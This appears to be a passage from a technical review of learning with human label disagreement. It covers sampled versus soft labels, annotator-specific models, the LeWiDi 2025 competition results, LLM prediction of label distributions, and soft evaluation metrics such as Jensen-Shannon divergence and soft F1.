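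| Votes per image in training | Soft labels | SLS | Multipass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |
| All (about 51) | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.494 |

With all the votes, SLS and soft labels were practically equal. Their accuracy was 87.0 and 86.9 per cent, their calibration was the same, and the small difference in cross-entropy could easily be chance (p = 0.70, over ten runs). Multipass was also statistically indistinguishable from SLS. Majority labels had a much worse cross-entropy of 0.728, and label smoothing had 0.626. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, had the highest accuracy (88.2 per cent) but a cross-entropy of 0.553.

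As a check, the researchers shuffled the vote distributions among the images before drawing labels, which kept the amount of disagreement the same but put it on the wrong images. Accuracy fell to 12 per cent and cross-entropy rose to 2.30, the value for a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. Random variation in the labels therefore can't replace each image's own votes.

With fewer votes, single labels beat soft labels at every size. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each comparison rests on five runs, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.031. None could be significant after correction for the 12 comparisons the researchers made (the table leaves out a second version of multipass with a different order). The pattern is also odd, since 50 votes drawn from about 51 should give almost the same soft label as the full set, yet the advantage of SLS was 0.034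 with 50 votes and 0.004 with all votes. The soft-label result also got worse between 25 and 50 votes. Differences between runs may account for some of this, although the methods shared the same data splits and most runs agreed on the direction.

The researchers suggest that single labels help when the few available votes misrepresent the full distribution. They found larger gains on images where the small sample differed more from the full set, but the correlation was only 0.05 to 0.16. Single labels may help because a network can memorize a fixed soft label, including its sampling error, more easily than a label that keeps changing.

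The labels need to be redrawn often. When the researchers drew new labels every epoch, cross-entropy was 0.503. It rose to 0.546 when they kept each draw for five epochs, to 0.605 for ten and to 0.669 for fifty. All five runs got worse at each of these longer intervals. At fifty epochs per draw, an image gets only four labels during training, and the network has time to fit each one as if it were the single right answer. Many draws would average out to the soft label, but the network gets too few for that average to matter. The problem is most extreme when a team draws one annotation per item while preparing its data and then trains only on those labels. Ordinary repeated labelling avoids the problem because every epoch includes all the annotations.

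These results all come from one dataset of small pictures and one type of network. The researchers note that they still have to test the methods on language data such as ChaosNLI. In real datasets with five annotators per item, the labels may also differ from those of five annotators chosen at random from 51.

### What a flat minimum means

The "basins" of the title are regions of low loss in the space of possible network weights. Training moves the weights downhill to the bottom of a basin, which can be narrow or wide. Researchers measure a basin's shape with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most sharply. Moving the weights a small distance d in that direction from the bottom raises the loss by about λd²/2.

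Networks trained with SLS ended up in flatter regions of the loss surface. With all the votes, λ was 105 for SLS and 242 for soft labels, so for d = 0.1 the loss rises by about 0.5 for SLS and 1.2 for soft labels. The gap persisted with 5 to 50 votes per image, where λ was between 98 and 114 for SLS and between 218 and 267 for soft labels. On images with high disagreement, both values were higher, and the SLS value was again half the soft-label value or less.

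Flat minima interest researchers because they often accompany good performance on new data. The usual intuition is that new data shift the loss landscape slightly, and this shift raises the loss less for a network in a wide valley. In this experiment, however, the flatter networks predicted the human votes no better when all the votes were available. The flattest network, with a λ of 18, was the useless one trained on shuffled votes. A network that gives nearly the same answer to every image has a flat loss because small changes to its weights hardly affect its answers, so flatness alone does not show that a network has learned anything.

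λ also depends on the size of the weights, not only on the predictions. In a network like ResNet-18, which rescales the signals between its layers, one can multiply many of the weights by a constant without changing any output, but doing so changes λ. A difference in curvature may therefore partly reflect a difference in the size of the weights.

The cause of the flatter minima is also uncertain. Multipass draws no labels at random once its order is set, yet its λ was 104, about the same as for SLS, so the researchers conclude that randomness alone is not the main explanation. But the label in multipass still changes from one epoch to the next, so its gradients deviate from the soft-label gradient in much the same way as with SLS. The result rules out random drawing as the cause, but this fluctuation could still explain the flatter minima.

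Networks trained with SLS were slightly better than those trained with soft labels at recognizing that an image came from a different dataset. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a related collection with other classes, one common score ranked an unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a familiar one with probability 0.819 for SLS and 0.810 for soft labels. SLS also reached its best result about 47 epochs sooner. These differences could be useful in practice, but they don't show that flatness was responsible.

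### Random choices in an ensemble

Cui and colleagues use drawn labels to train an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions they combine. Their default method, Random Select, takes each item's training label from one randomly chosen annotator. They then freeze the models and learn each one's weight in the combined prediction, using soft labels as the target.

For this second stage they compare three losses, "random", "mean" and "all", which combine models, not annotations. The "random" loss scores one model at a time, chosen with probability equal to its weight. The "mean" loss averages the predictions and scores the result, and the "all" loss scores every model and averages the losses. Suppose two equally weighted models give the running comment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their average, 0.6, matches the soft label, so the "mean" loss is 0.67, the lowest possible. The "all" loss is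 0.92, because neither model is close to 0.6 by itself. The "mean" loss lets the models' errors offset each other, while the "all" loss favours models that fit the votes individually.

The "random" loss equals the "all" loss on average, just as SLS equals soft-label training on average, so comparing these two losses is another test of the effect of noise. The table shows cross-entropy on test data from the four datasets of the 2023 LeWiDi competition. The researchers ran each loss with an added term that either rewarded or penalized disagreement between the models.

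| Dataset | Disagreement rewarded: random / mean / all | Disagreement penalized: random / mean / all |
|---|---|---|
| Misogyny in Arabic | 0.610 / 0.605 / 0.572 | 0.680 / 0.599 / 0.601 |
| Abusive dialogue | 0.241 / 0.248 / 0.294 | 0.248 / 0.242 / 0.231 |
| Immigration and Brexit | 0.347 / 0.662 / 0.460 | 0.449 / 0.374 / 0.349 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.518 / 0.516 / 0.524 | 0.533 / 0.517 / 0.528 |

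No loss function was best in every comparison. When the models gained from disagreeing, "random" did better than "all" on three of the four datasets. When they didn't, "random" did worse on all four. The differences are widest on the Brexit data, which has only 168 test tweets. On the offensive tweets, which have 3,057, the six results are within 0.02 of each other. These results give no reason to prefer or avoid a noisy loss.

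The study's headline result, a fall in cross-entropy of up to 78 per cent compared with a single model trained on soft labels, is not evidence for drawn labels either. The ensemble differs from the single model in many ways besides its labels, and the single model is very weak. Its cross-entropy was between 0.77 and 0.99 on the four datasets, whereas a system that ignores the text and always predicts an even split would score 0.69. The study reports its average Manhattan distance from the annotators on the abusive dialogue as 4.81, though the distance between two distributions can't exceed 2.

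### Do large models gain more from separate labels?

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 training methods. The comparison led to the hypothesis that large models gain more from separate labels because single labels leave them more freedom. The idea is appealing because a soft label of (0.6, 0.4) seems to prescribe exact probabilities, while a copy of the example labelled "offensive" only pushes the model towards a higher probability for that label, and a flexible model might make better use of that freedom.

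The derivation above shows that the loss allows no such freedom. The copies labelled "not offensive" push the prediction the other way, and the total loss on the five copies is lowest at exactly 0.6, as it is with the soft label. The equation holds for any prediction, so it holds for any weights in a model of any size. A larger model can represent more functions, but if items have equal numbers of annotations, a function with a lower soft-label loss also has a lower loss on the separate copies, so freedom in this sense can't explain a difference between the methods.

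If large models do gain more, the reason must be a practical difference between the methods, and the number of updates is an obvious candidate. Developers usually train large pretrained models for only a few epochs. With 1,000 comments, five annotations each and batches of 32, three epochs amount to 94 updates with soft labels and 469 with separate labels. A model that needs more than 94 updates would do better with separate labels, but might do just as well with soft labels if trained for 15 epochs.

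Noise is a more interesting candidate because large models can memorize their training data more easily, so they may have more to gain from labels that keep changing. The results for 5 to 50 votes in *Same Target, Different Basins* are consistent with this, but they come from a network of one size. Peterson and colleagues' networks varied in depth, which is a rough guide to size at best. Cross-entropy against human votes was 0.35 with drawn labels and 0.34 with soft labels for a 15-layer network, and 0.34 and 0.35 for a 164-layer network. On 2,000 new images with ground-truth labels, drawn labels helped the deeper network more (0.41 against 0.48) than the shallower one (0.47 against 0.48). But one network can't establish a trend, and the very deep PyramidNet gained only 0.02.

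A proper test would train models of several sizes with both methods, give them the same number of updates, weight the copies so every item counts equally, and tune each method's settings separately. If the advantage of separate labels still grew with size, gradient noise would be the likely cause.

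## Predicting each annotator's own labels

An annotator model predicts how a particular annotator would label an item. To do this, it uses the record of who gave each label, which soft labels and repeated labelling leave out. This can work only if annotators have stable habits, and the four people who labelled VariErr seem to. According to *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), they used the three labels in different proportions, and some pairs agreed more often than others.

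### One output per annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a network with a separate output for each annotator:

1. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns the text into a list h of 768 numbers. All annotators share this encoder.
2. Each annotator j has a small layer with its own weights, which turns h into class probabilities: q_j = softmax(W_j h + b_j).
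3. The loss for an item is the sum of −ln q_j(y_j) over the annotators who labelled it, where y_j is annotator j's label.
4. For a new text, every output gives a prediction. A user who needs a single answer takes the majority.

An annotator who didn't label a comment adds nothing to its loss, so training on that comment doesn't update their output layer. The model's predictions for that annotator can still improve, because training on the comment updates the shared encoder.

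Davani and colleagues tested the network on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. They compared the network with a model trained on majority labels and with two other models that predict each annotator's labels, an ensemble and a multi-label model. The ensemble has a separate BERT model for each annotator. The multi-label model has a single layer with 18 outputs, each giving the probability that one annotator marks the post as hateful.

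| Model | F1, majority labels | F1, individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Separate outputs | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The ensemble did worst on majority labels, presumably because each of its models learned from only one annotator's posts. The network with separate outputs did best, even though the majority-label model had trained on exactly the labels it had to predict. Part of the network's lead may be due to thresholds, since the majority-label model flagged too many posts (50 per cent precision, 69 per cent recall), while the network's precision and recall were nearly equal.

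As described, the multi-label model and the separate outputs can represent the same predictions, because a softmax over two classes depends only on the difference between their logits. The 2.5-point gap between them therefore probably comes from training details rather than the architecture.

A network with a separate output for each annotator needs many labels from each of them. On a dataset of Reddit posts labelled for six emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators had given fewer than 1,000 labels. Only 1.6 to 4 per cent of labels were positive, so some outputs had no positive example to learn from. The network beat the majority-label model on two of the six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the network beat the majority-label model on four emotions, though the score ranges still largely overlapped.

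The variance of a post's predicted labels also indicates how much annotators disagree about it. On the Gab posts, this variance correlated with disagreement better than the usual measures of model uncertainty did. But a plain BERT model that Davani and colleagues trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. A team that only wants to find contested posts may not need to model each annotator.

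### Learned annotator embeddings

Many crowdsourced datasets have hundreds of annotators with only a few dozen labels each, too few to train a separate output for each annotator. Xu and Jurgens consider this the main limitation of separate outputs and describe embeddings as the alternative that scales. An embedding is a list of numbers that the model learns for each annotator and takes as part of its input, so all annotators can share one output layer.

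Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, add the annotator's embedding a to the vector e of the marker at the start of the text, from which BERT predicts the class:

e′ = e + α · a, where α = (W_s s) · (W_a a)

Here s is the average of the text's word vectors, and W_s and W_a are matrices that the model learns. The weight α depends on both the text and the annotator, so a person's habits can count for more on some texts than on others.

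They also tried a second kind of vector, the annotation embedding. The model learns a vector v_c for each label c and averages these vectors over the labels the annotator gave to other items. The result is Σ_c f(c) v_c, where f(c) is the share of those labels that are c. It therefore reflects only how often the annotator used each label, not which texts they gave it to.

That was enough to produce most of the gain on one dataset, where 1,481 people rated the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. BERT predicted 47.1 per cent of individual ratings correctly from the text alone, 60.2 per cent with annotator embeddings, 62.9 per cent with annotation embeddings and 64.6 per cent with both. Much of what the model learned about these people may therefore have been as simple as who prefers the middle of the scale. On the offensive tweets from the 2023 competition, which have only two classes,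 the best of the three embedding setups raised accuracy from 75.1 to 76.7 per cent.

### Past labels in a prompt

A large language model can also learn an annotator's habits from examples in its prompt. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition using this approach. Sorensen and Choi trained Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, in two rounds. The first round used more than 40 other datasets with varied answers. The second used the competition's training data, arranged so that all the examples in a prompt came from the same annotator.

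To predict a label, the system builds a prompt of up to 3,000 tokens containing the annotator's demographic details, as many of their past labels as will fit (16 to 35 on average, depending on the dataset), and finally the new item. The system then computes the model's probability for every possible label instead of letting the model write an answer. Prediction is slow because every pair of annotator and item needs its own long prompt. Predicting the 18,693 test labels of one dataset took 23.5 hours on a single graphics processor.

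*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system that came second. The system gave a language model ten of the annotator's past labels and took the model's most probable answer. Choosing examples that covered the annotator's different labels gave more consistent results than choosing them at random or by similarity to the new item.

### From individual predictions to a distribution

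Suppose a model predicts that three annotators have chances of 60, 30 and 90 per cent, respectively, of calling a comment offensive. The average is 60 per cent. Counting votes first converts each probability to a yes or no answer, here yes, no and yes, so the predicted share of annotators who call the comment offensive is two thirds.

If the probabilities are accurate, their average is the expected share of "offensive" labels among the three annotators. The vote share can be far from this average. If all three probabilities are 60 per cent, the average is 60 per cent, but the vote share is 100 per cent because every predicted answer is "offensive".

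Even so, the average doesn't always score better than the vote share. Three annotators can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With probabilities of 60, 30 and 90 per cent and independent labels, the chances of these outcomes are 3, 31, 50 and 16 per cent. The expected Manhattan distance from the actual split is then 0.39 for the average and 0.35 for the vote share, which in this case matches the most likely outcome. With three probabilities of 60 per cent, the expected distance is 0.46 for the average and 0.80 for the vote share.

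Sorensen and Choi chose between the methods by testing them on development data. They submitted averaged probabilities for two of the four datasets and, for the other two, a distribution halfway between the averaged probabilities and the vote shares. Ignatev and colleagues counted votes instead.

An annotator model can also predict labels that nobody collected. About three of the 18 annotators labelled each Gab post, but the network of Davani and colleagues predicts how all 18 would label it. These predictions can be combined to estimate how the whole pool would divide. The estimate is a poor guide to the wider public unless the 18 annotators resemble it.

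### The 2025 competition

The competition had a distribution task and an individual task on each of four datasets:

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Labels | Items | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | whether a reply on Twitter or Reddit is ironic, in nine languages | yes or no | 18,778 | 506 |
| Sarcasm | how sarcastic a response to an imagined situation is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
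| Paraphrase | how closely two questions match in meaning | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| Inference (VariErr) | how a hypothesis relates to its premise | one or more of three classes | 500 | 4 |

Leonardelli and colleagues count 15 teams, but their leaderboard lists 13 teams and two baselines. Nine of these teams attempted the individual task. The next table gives the scores of the three best systems overall and of a baseline that always predicts the most frequent distribution or label in the training data. Lower scores are better, but scores in different rows can't be compared because the metrics differ. Twinhter, in third place, is a BERT model that takes a text and an annotator's details as a pair.

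| Dataset and task | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, distribution | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
| Sarcasm, distribution | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 |
| Paraphrase, distribution | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Inference, distribution | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 |
| Irony, individuals | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm, individuals | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
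| Paraphrase, individuals | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference, individuals | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The prompted language models did best on the two large datasets and twinhter on the two small ones. The small datasets have only 50 test items each, so a score of 1.200 on paraphrase distributions still tied for first with 0.983. Annotators of the small datasets had also explained every label in writing, and all three systems used the explanations.

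Irony was the hardest dataset for predicting individual annotators' labels. The winner got 28.9 per cent of labels wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for a baseline that always chose the most frequent label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Predicting the distribution of labels was easier. The winner's Manhattan distance of 0.422 means its predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline.

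Individuals are hard to predict partly because they contradict themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. If a person's two answers to the same yes-or-no question differ that often, even a perfect model of that person will get about 15 per cent of single answers wrong if the inconsistency is spread evenly over the items, and 25 per cent if the person answers half the items at random and the rest consistently. An error of 28.9 per cent may therefore be closer to the lowest achievable error than it looks, although nobody in the competition measured how consistent the irony annotators were.

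All three top systems built their distributions from predictions for individual annotators, which Leonardelli and colleagues take as a sign that understanding annotators' behaviour improves predictions generally. However, two specialised systems each tied for first place on a distribution task without modelling annotators. PromotionGo scored 0.428 on irony using several multilingual models trained on extra translated data with a loss that matched the metric. Uncertain Mis(Takes) scored 0.308 on inference by having a language model generate 128 explanations per item and measuring how far they diverged. DeMeVa came second on individual irony labels but only sixth on irony distributions. This difference could mean that counting votes discarded useful information, though the systems also differ in other ways.

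The winner's distributions also benefited from information that a real application might not have, because Sorensen and Choi averaged the predictions for the people who had actually labelled each item. A newspaper, for example, doesn't know in advance which of its readers will see a comment.

### Past labels or demographic details

Sorensen and Choi tested which parts of their system mattered by removing them. With one past label in the prompt instead of many, scores got worse on all four datasets and both tasks, significantly in seven of the eight cases. The error on individual paraphrase ratings rose from 0.119 to 0.216. The model had been trained on prompts full of examples, which may explain some of its worse performance on such short ones. Removing the demographic details made a significant difference only on irony, where the individual error rose from 0.289 to 0.295.

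McMaster, the fourth-placed team, reported the opposite for its smaller RoBERTa model, which improved when given demographic details, especially nationality and ethnicity. But every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so these details could have helped the model recognize individual annotators.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about an annotator helps a model predict that person's ratings. They combined five datasets, totaling 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators in the United States. The ratings covered the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment of texts and the safety of chatbot conversations. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 to predict individual ratings from the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with the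 annotator's ID number.

For new texts labelled by known annotators, the demographic details improved predictions on all five tasks, but the ID improved them much more. Adding the details to the ID made no substantial difference. The details helped mainly with annotators whose combination of details was unique in the test data. If a dataset has only one Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies him as well as an ID would. The details brought no consistent gain for annotators who shared a common profile, where the model would have had to learn how a type of person rates.

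(Deng and colleagues had also tried writing the ID into the text, and it lowered accuracy, even on the same sentiment ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues used a much larger model, which may be why it worked for them.)

The evidence is mixed. In a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, demographic details improved predictions and IDs made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues also note that an annotator's background seems to matter most when the text concerns their own group. For example, Muslim immigrants labelled the tweets about immigration and Brexit differently from the other annotators. There is less reason to expect such a pattern in politeness ratings of work emails. Age, gender, race and education may also be the wrong details to collect. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which people's moral values influenced what they found offensive more than their geographic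 or cultural background did.

### New annotators

All the competition's test annotators were also in its training data, so it can't show whether any of its systems would work for new annotators. Deng and colleagues and Orlikowski and colleagues both tested models on new annotators by keeping some annotators out of the training data. The figures below are Deng and colleagues' results for BERT, as the percentage of individual labels it predicted correctly. The first figure in each pair is for the text alone, and the second is for the text with annotator embeddings.

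| Dataset | Known annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 47.1 → 60.2 | 43.9 → 40.8 |
| Emotions | 63.0 → 70.0 | 62.9 → 62.0 |
| Humour | 54.3 → 58.2 | 54.3 → 53.5 |
| Inference (CommitmentBank) | 40.8 → 44.2 | 40.8 → 40.3 |
| Offensive tweets | 75.1 → 75.7 | 74.9 → 73.9 |

As Deng and colleagues report, performance drops only minimally for new annotators on four of the five datasets. But the gain from the embeddings also disappears, and a model without them would have done slightly better on every dataset. This is expected, because an untrained embedding contains no information about its annotator. A new annotator's age and education, by contrast, are available from the start, yet Orlikowski and colleagues found that such demographic details gave their model a negligible advantage over the text alone.

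When a new annotator has labelled a few items, a prompted model can use those labels without further training. Sorensen and Choi list this as a potential advantage of their system. It could be tested by holding out some annotators during training and then giving the model, say, ten of their labels at prediction time. If this worked, a filter that each reader can adjust would need only a handful of judgments from each new reader.

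### Language models without annotator records

Many datasets don't record which annotator gave each label, and some tasks have no annotators yet. In either case, a team can still prompt a language model to predict how people's labels for an item would be split.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, three groups of emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. It compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which developers had trained to reason by rewarding correct answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The models ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Each model either stated what percentage of annotators would say yes or answered the question ten times, and the researchers counted its answers. Stating a percentage worked much better, coming closer to the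 annotators' split in 98 per cent of comparisons on contested items.

Reasoning models came closer than ordinary ones in only 18 per cent of comparisons on contested items, and longer reasoning didn't significantly help on those items. Ordinary models, though, usually improved when prompted to think step by step. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer may leave a model poorly suited to questions with several.

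The contested items are an odd test, however, because the researchers chose them so that the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators. A model that always answered "50 per cent" would never be off by more than 17 points, so it could do well without being able to tell contested items from clear ones. On a random sample, where most items are less divisive, reasoning models came closer in 62 per cent of comparisons. They won 40 per cent of comparisons on how well predicted disagreement correlated with real disagreement, but the difference was not significant. The case against reasoning models is therefore weaker than it appears from the 18 per cent result, and it may not apply to reasoning models newer than DeepSeek-R1.

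Examples in the prompt don't reliably help. Five examples brought models closer to the annotators in 80 per cent of comparisons on a random sample of hate speech, but in none on chatbot preferences. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to consider several perspectives, such as those of Muslim immigrants on the Brexit tweets. This was workable without examples, but with them the models often missed the full range of human judgments. In the 2025 competition, the BoN Appetit team sampled several answers per item from a language model and got 41.4 per cent of individual irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for the baseline. The winning system would also have done worse than that baseline without its two rounds of training, getting 33.6 per cent wrong.

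Larger models don't reliably do better. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) compared models of different sizes on 300 TikTok posts about a German state election. On whether a post was intolerant, a question that divided annotators, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was closer to the human labels than the 27-billion-parameter version, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.13 compared with 0.22. In the other family tested, Qwen 2.5 VL, the largest model was best on two of the three contested questions but not on intolerance.

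Another approach is to tell the model to answer as a person with a given demographic profile. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open models and 43,402 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness and politeness. It scored each predicted distribution from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the relevant group's ratings. Without a profile, all the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile moved the instruction-tuned models closer to majority groups and further from the minority groups that profiles are often meant to represent, most of all on offensiveness.

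One of their examples shows how a profile can go wrong. Four men and four women rated how offensive a comment about laws on women's bodies was. Two of the women chose the lowest of the five ratings, one the middle and one the highest. When the prompt described a woman, Llama with 70 billion parameters gave 84 per cent to the lowest rating. This raised the similarity between its predictions and the women's ratings only from 0.64 to 0.67, whereas describing a man raised the similarity to the men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91. Eight people are too few to support general claims about men and women, but the model evidently predicted near-unanimity among women whose ratings were divided.

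Language models tend to depart from people's labels on texts that people disagree about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models' average agreement with a held-out human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a single person's label is harder to guess when people disagree. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a study by Kulmizev and colleagues from the same year that directly compared human and model label distributions. It found that models' labels partly reproduce human disagreement but also vary in ways specific to each model. A team could therefore use a language model to pick out items that need more annotators, but it would still have to collect those annotators' labels to find out how they divide.

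## Metrics that compare predicted and human distributions

Accuracy, the usual score for a classifier, measures only how often the most probable class matches the majority label. Three of five annotators found the running example offensive, so predictions of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) both count as correct, although only the second matches the annotators' split. A soft metric compares the whole predicted distribution with the soft label.

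### Scoring one comment

Cross-entropy and KL divergence are soft metrics that are also used as training losses. If the human distribution is (0.6, 0.4) and the model predicts (0.8, 0.2), cross-entropy is 0.778 and KL divergence is 0.105. Both are infinite if the model gives zero probability to a class that an annotator chose.

Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

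JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

For the comment, m is (0.7, 0.3). With logarithms to base 2, the two divergences are 0.033 and 0.037, and their average is 0.035. Kurniawan and colleagues average this divergence over all items and subtract the result from one, so that a higher score is better. The score runs from 0 to 1, and for this comment it is 0.965.

The remaining two metrics don't use logarithms. Manhattan distance is Σ_c |p(c) − q(c)| = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, out of a maximum of 2. Soft accuracy is the overlap between the two distributions, Σ_c min(p(c), q(c)) = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 for this comment, averaged over all items. The table shows all six metrics for four predictions on the same comment.

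| Metric | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.673 | 0.778 | 0.754 | infinite |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.105 | 0.081 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon score | 1 | 0.965 | 0.971 | 0.764 |
| Manhattan distance | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Soft accuracy | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The predictions (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) are both 20 percentage points off the human distribution of (0.6, 0.4), so they get equal scores on Manhattan distance and soft accuracy. On the three metrics with logarithms, (0.4, 0.6) scores slightly better, although it puts the wrong label in the majority, because (0.8, 0.2) gives too little probability to the minority's label.

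### Entropy correlation

Entropy correlation, which Uma and colleagues used in 2020, measures how well a model predicts which items will divide people. It is the Pearson correlation, across a set of items, between the entropy of the human labels and the entropy of the model's predictions. Each entropy is first divided by the highest value possible for the number of classes.

The correlation between human and predicted entropy can be perfect even if the model predicts the wrong class for every item. Suppose annotators split 100 to 0, 90 to 10 and 60 to 40 over three comments, and a model predicts 0 to 100, 10 to 90 and 40 to 60. Reversing a split doesn't change its entropy, so the correlation is 1. The model's accuracy is 0 and its soft accuracy is 0.33.

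Entropy correlation also ignores the overall level of disagreement. A model whose entropies are all half the human ones gets a perfect score, and the correlation is undefined for a model with the same entropy on every item. The metric is useful for deciding which items need more annotators, but it can't replace one that compares class probabilities.

### Ordered scales and individual annotators

Manhattan distance ignores how far apart two ratings are on a scale. In the sarcasm dataset from the 2025 LeWiDi competition, someone imagines that Steve says "hi!" and replies "hi". Four annotators rated the reply's sarcasm 1, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 6, which gives a soft label of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0, 0). If a model wrongly assigns the 0.25 for rating 3 to rating 6, that is a worse mistake than assigning it to rating 4, but the Manhattan distance is 0.5 in both cases.

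Wasserstein distance takes the order of the labels into account. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps. Moving 0.25 of the probability from label 3 to label 4 takes 0.25 units of work, and moving it from 3 to 6 takes 0.75. If every move counted as one step, whatever the distance, the result would be half the Manhattan distance.

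Leonardelli and colleagues note that Wasserstein distances can't be compared directly across datasets because the upper limit depends on the dataset. It is 5 on the sarcasm scale and 10 on the paraphrase scale, which runs from −5 to 5. Relative to these limits, the best paraphrase score is better than the best sarcasm score (about 10 per cent of the maximum versus 15 per cent), even though its raw distance is larger (0.983 versus 0.746).

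For predictions of individual annotators' labels, the competition used the error rate, which is the share of an item's annotators whose label the system got wrong, averaged over items. Suppose the annotators of the running example answered yes, yes, yes, no, no, and a system predicts yes, yes, no, yes, no. The system has the distribution exactly right, but its error rate is 0.4. A low error rate does guarantee a close distribution if the system gets its distribution by counting its predicted labels. Each wrong label then shifts at most one vote from one class to another, so the Manhattan distance is at most twice the error rate.

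Because the average is over items, annotations on items with fewer annotators count more. The irony dataset has between 2 and 21 annotators per item, so one wrong label on the smallest items adds as much error as ten or eleven on the largest. For ratings, instead of marking each prediction right or wrong, the competition took the absolute difference between the predicted and actual ratings and divided it by the length of the scale. Predicting 1 for someone who answered 3 on the sarcasm scale gives an error of 2/5 = 0.4.

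### Soft accuracy from fuzzy sets

Soft accuracy comes from remote sensing, where researchers classify patches of satellite images as land, water and so on. A patch often contains more than one category, so the correct answer is a mixture. *A Fuzzy Set-Based Accuracy Assessment of Soft Classifications* (Binaghi, Brivio and colleagues, 1999) used fuzzy set theory to extend the error matrix, a table showing which classes a classifier confuses, to such mixtures. Kurniawan and colleagues applied the approach to human label variation.

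An item can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree between 0 and 1, whereas it belongs to an ordinary set either fully or not at all. Kurniawan and colleagues treat each class as a fuzzy set of items. The comment belongs to "offensive" to degree 0.6 in the annotators' labels and 0.8 in the model's prediction. The size of a fuzzy set is the sum of its members' degrees, and the intersection of two fuzzy sets usually takes the smaller degree for each item.

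These two rules are enough to generalise precision and recall. Ordinary precision is the number of items that the model correctly assigns to a class, divided by the number it assigns to that class. Ordinary recall divides by the number that truly belong there. Let P_ic be the share of annotators who gave item i class c, and Q_ic the model's probability. Then

soft precision_c = Σ_i min(P_ic, Q_ic) / Σ_i Q_ic

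soft recall_c = Σ_i min(P_ic, Q_ic) / Σ_i P_ic

Soft F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 Σ_i min(P_ic, Q_ic) / Σ_i (P_ic + Q_ic).

Suppose the dataset has a second comment that all annotators found inoffensive, and the model predicts (0.2, 0.8) for it. For "offensive", the overlap is 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, the model's total is 1.0 and the annotators' total is 0.6. Soft recall is therefore 1 and soft precision is 0.6, so the model assigns too much probability to "offensive". Soft F1 is 0.75 for "offensive" and 0.83 for "not offensive". Their average, 0.79, is the soft macro F1, which weights rare and common classes equally.

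Soft micro F1 instead adds up the overlaps and totals for all classes before dividing. If every item's probabilities add up to one, both totals equal the number of items, so soft micro F1 equals soft accuracy, which is 0.8 here. If annotators are also unanimous on every item and the model always assigns all its probability to one class, soft accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

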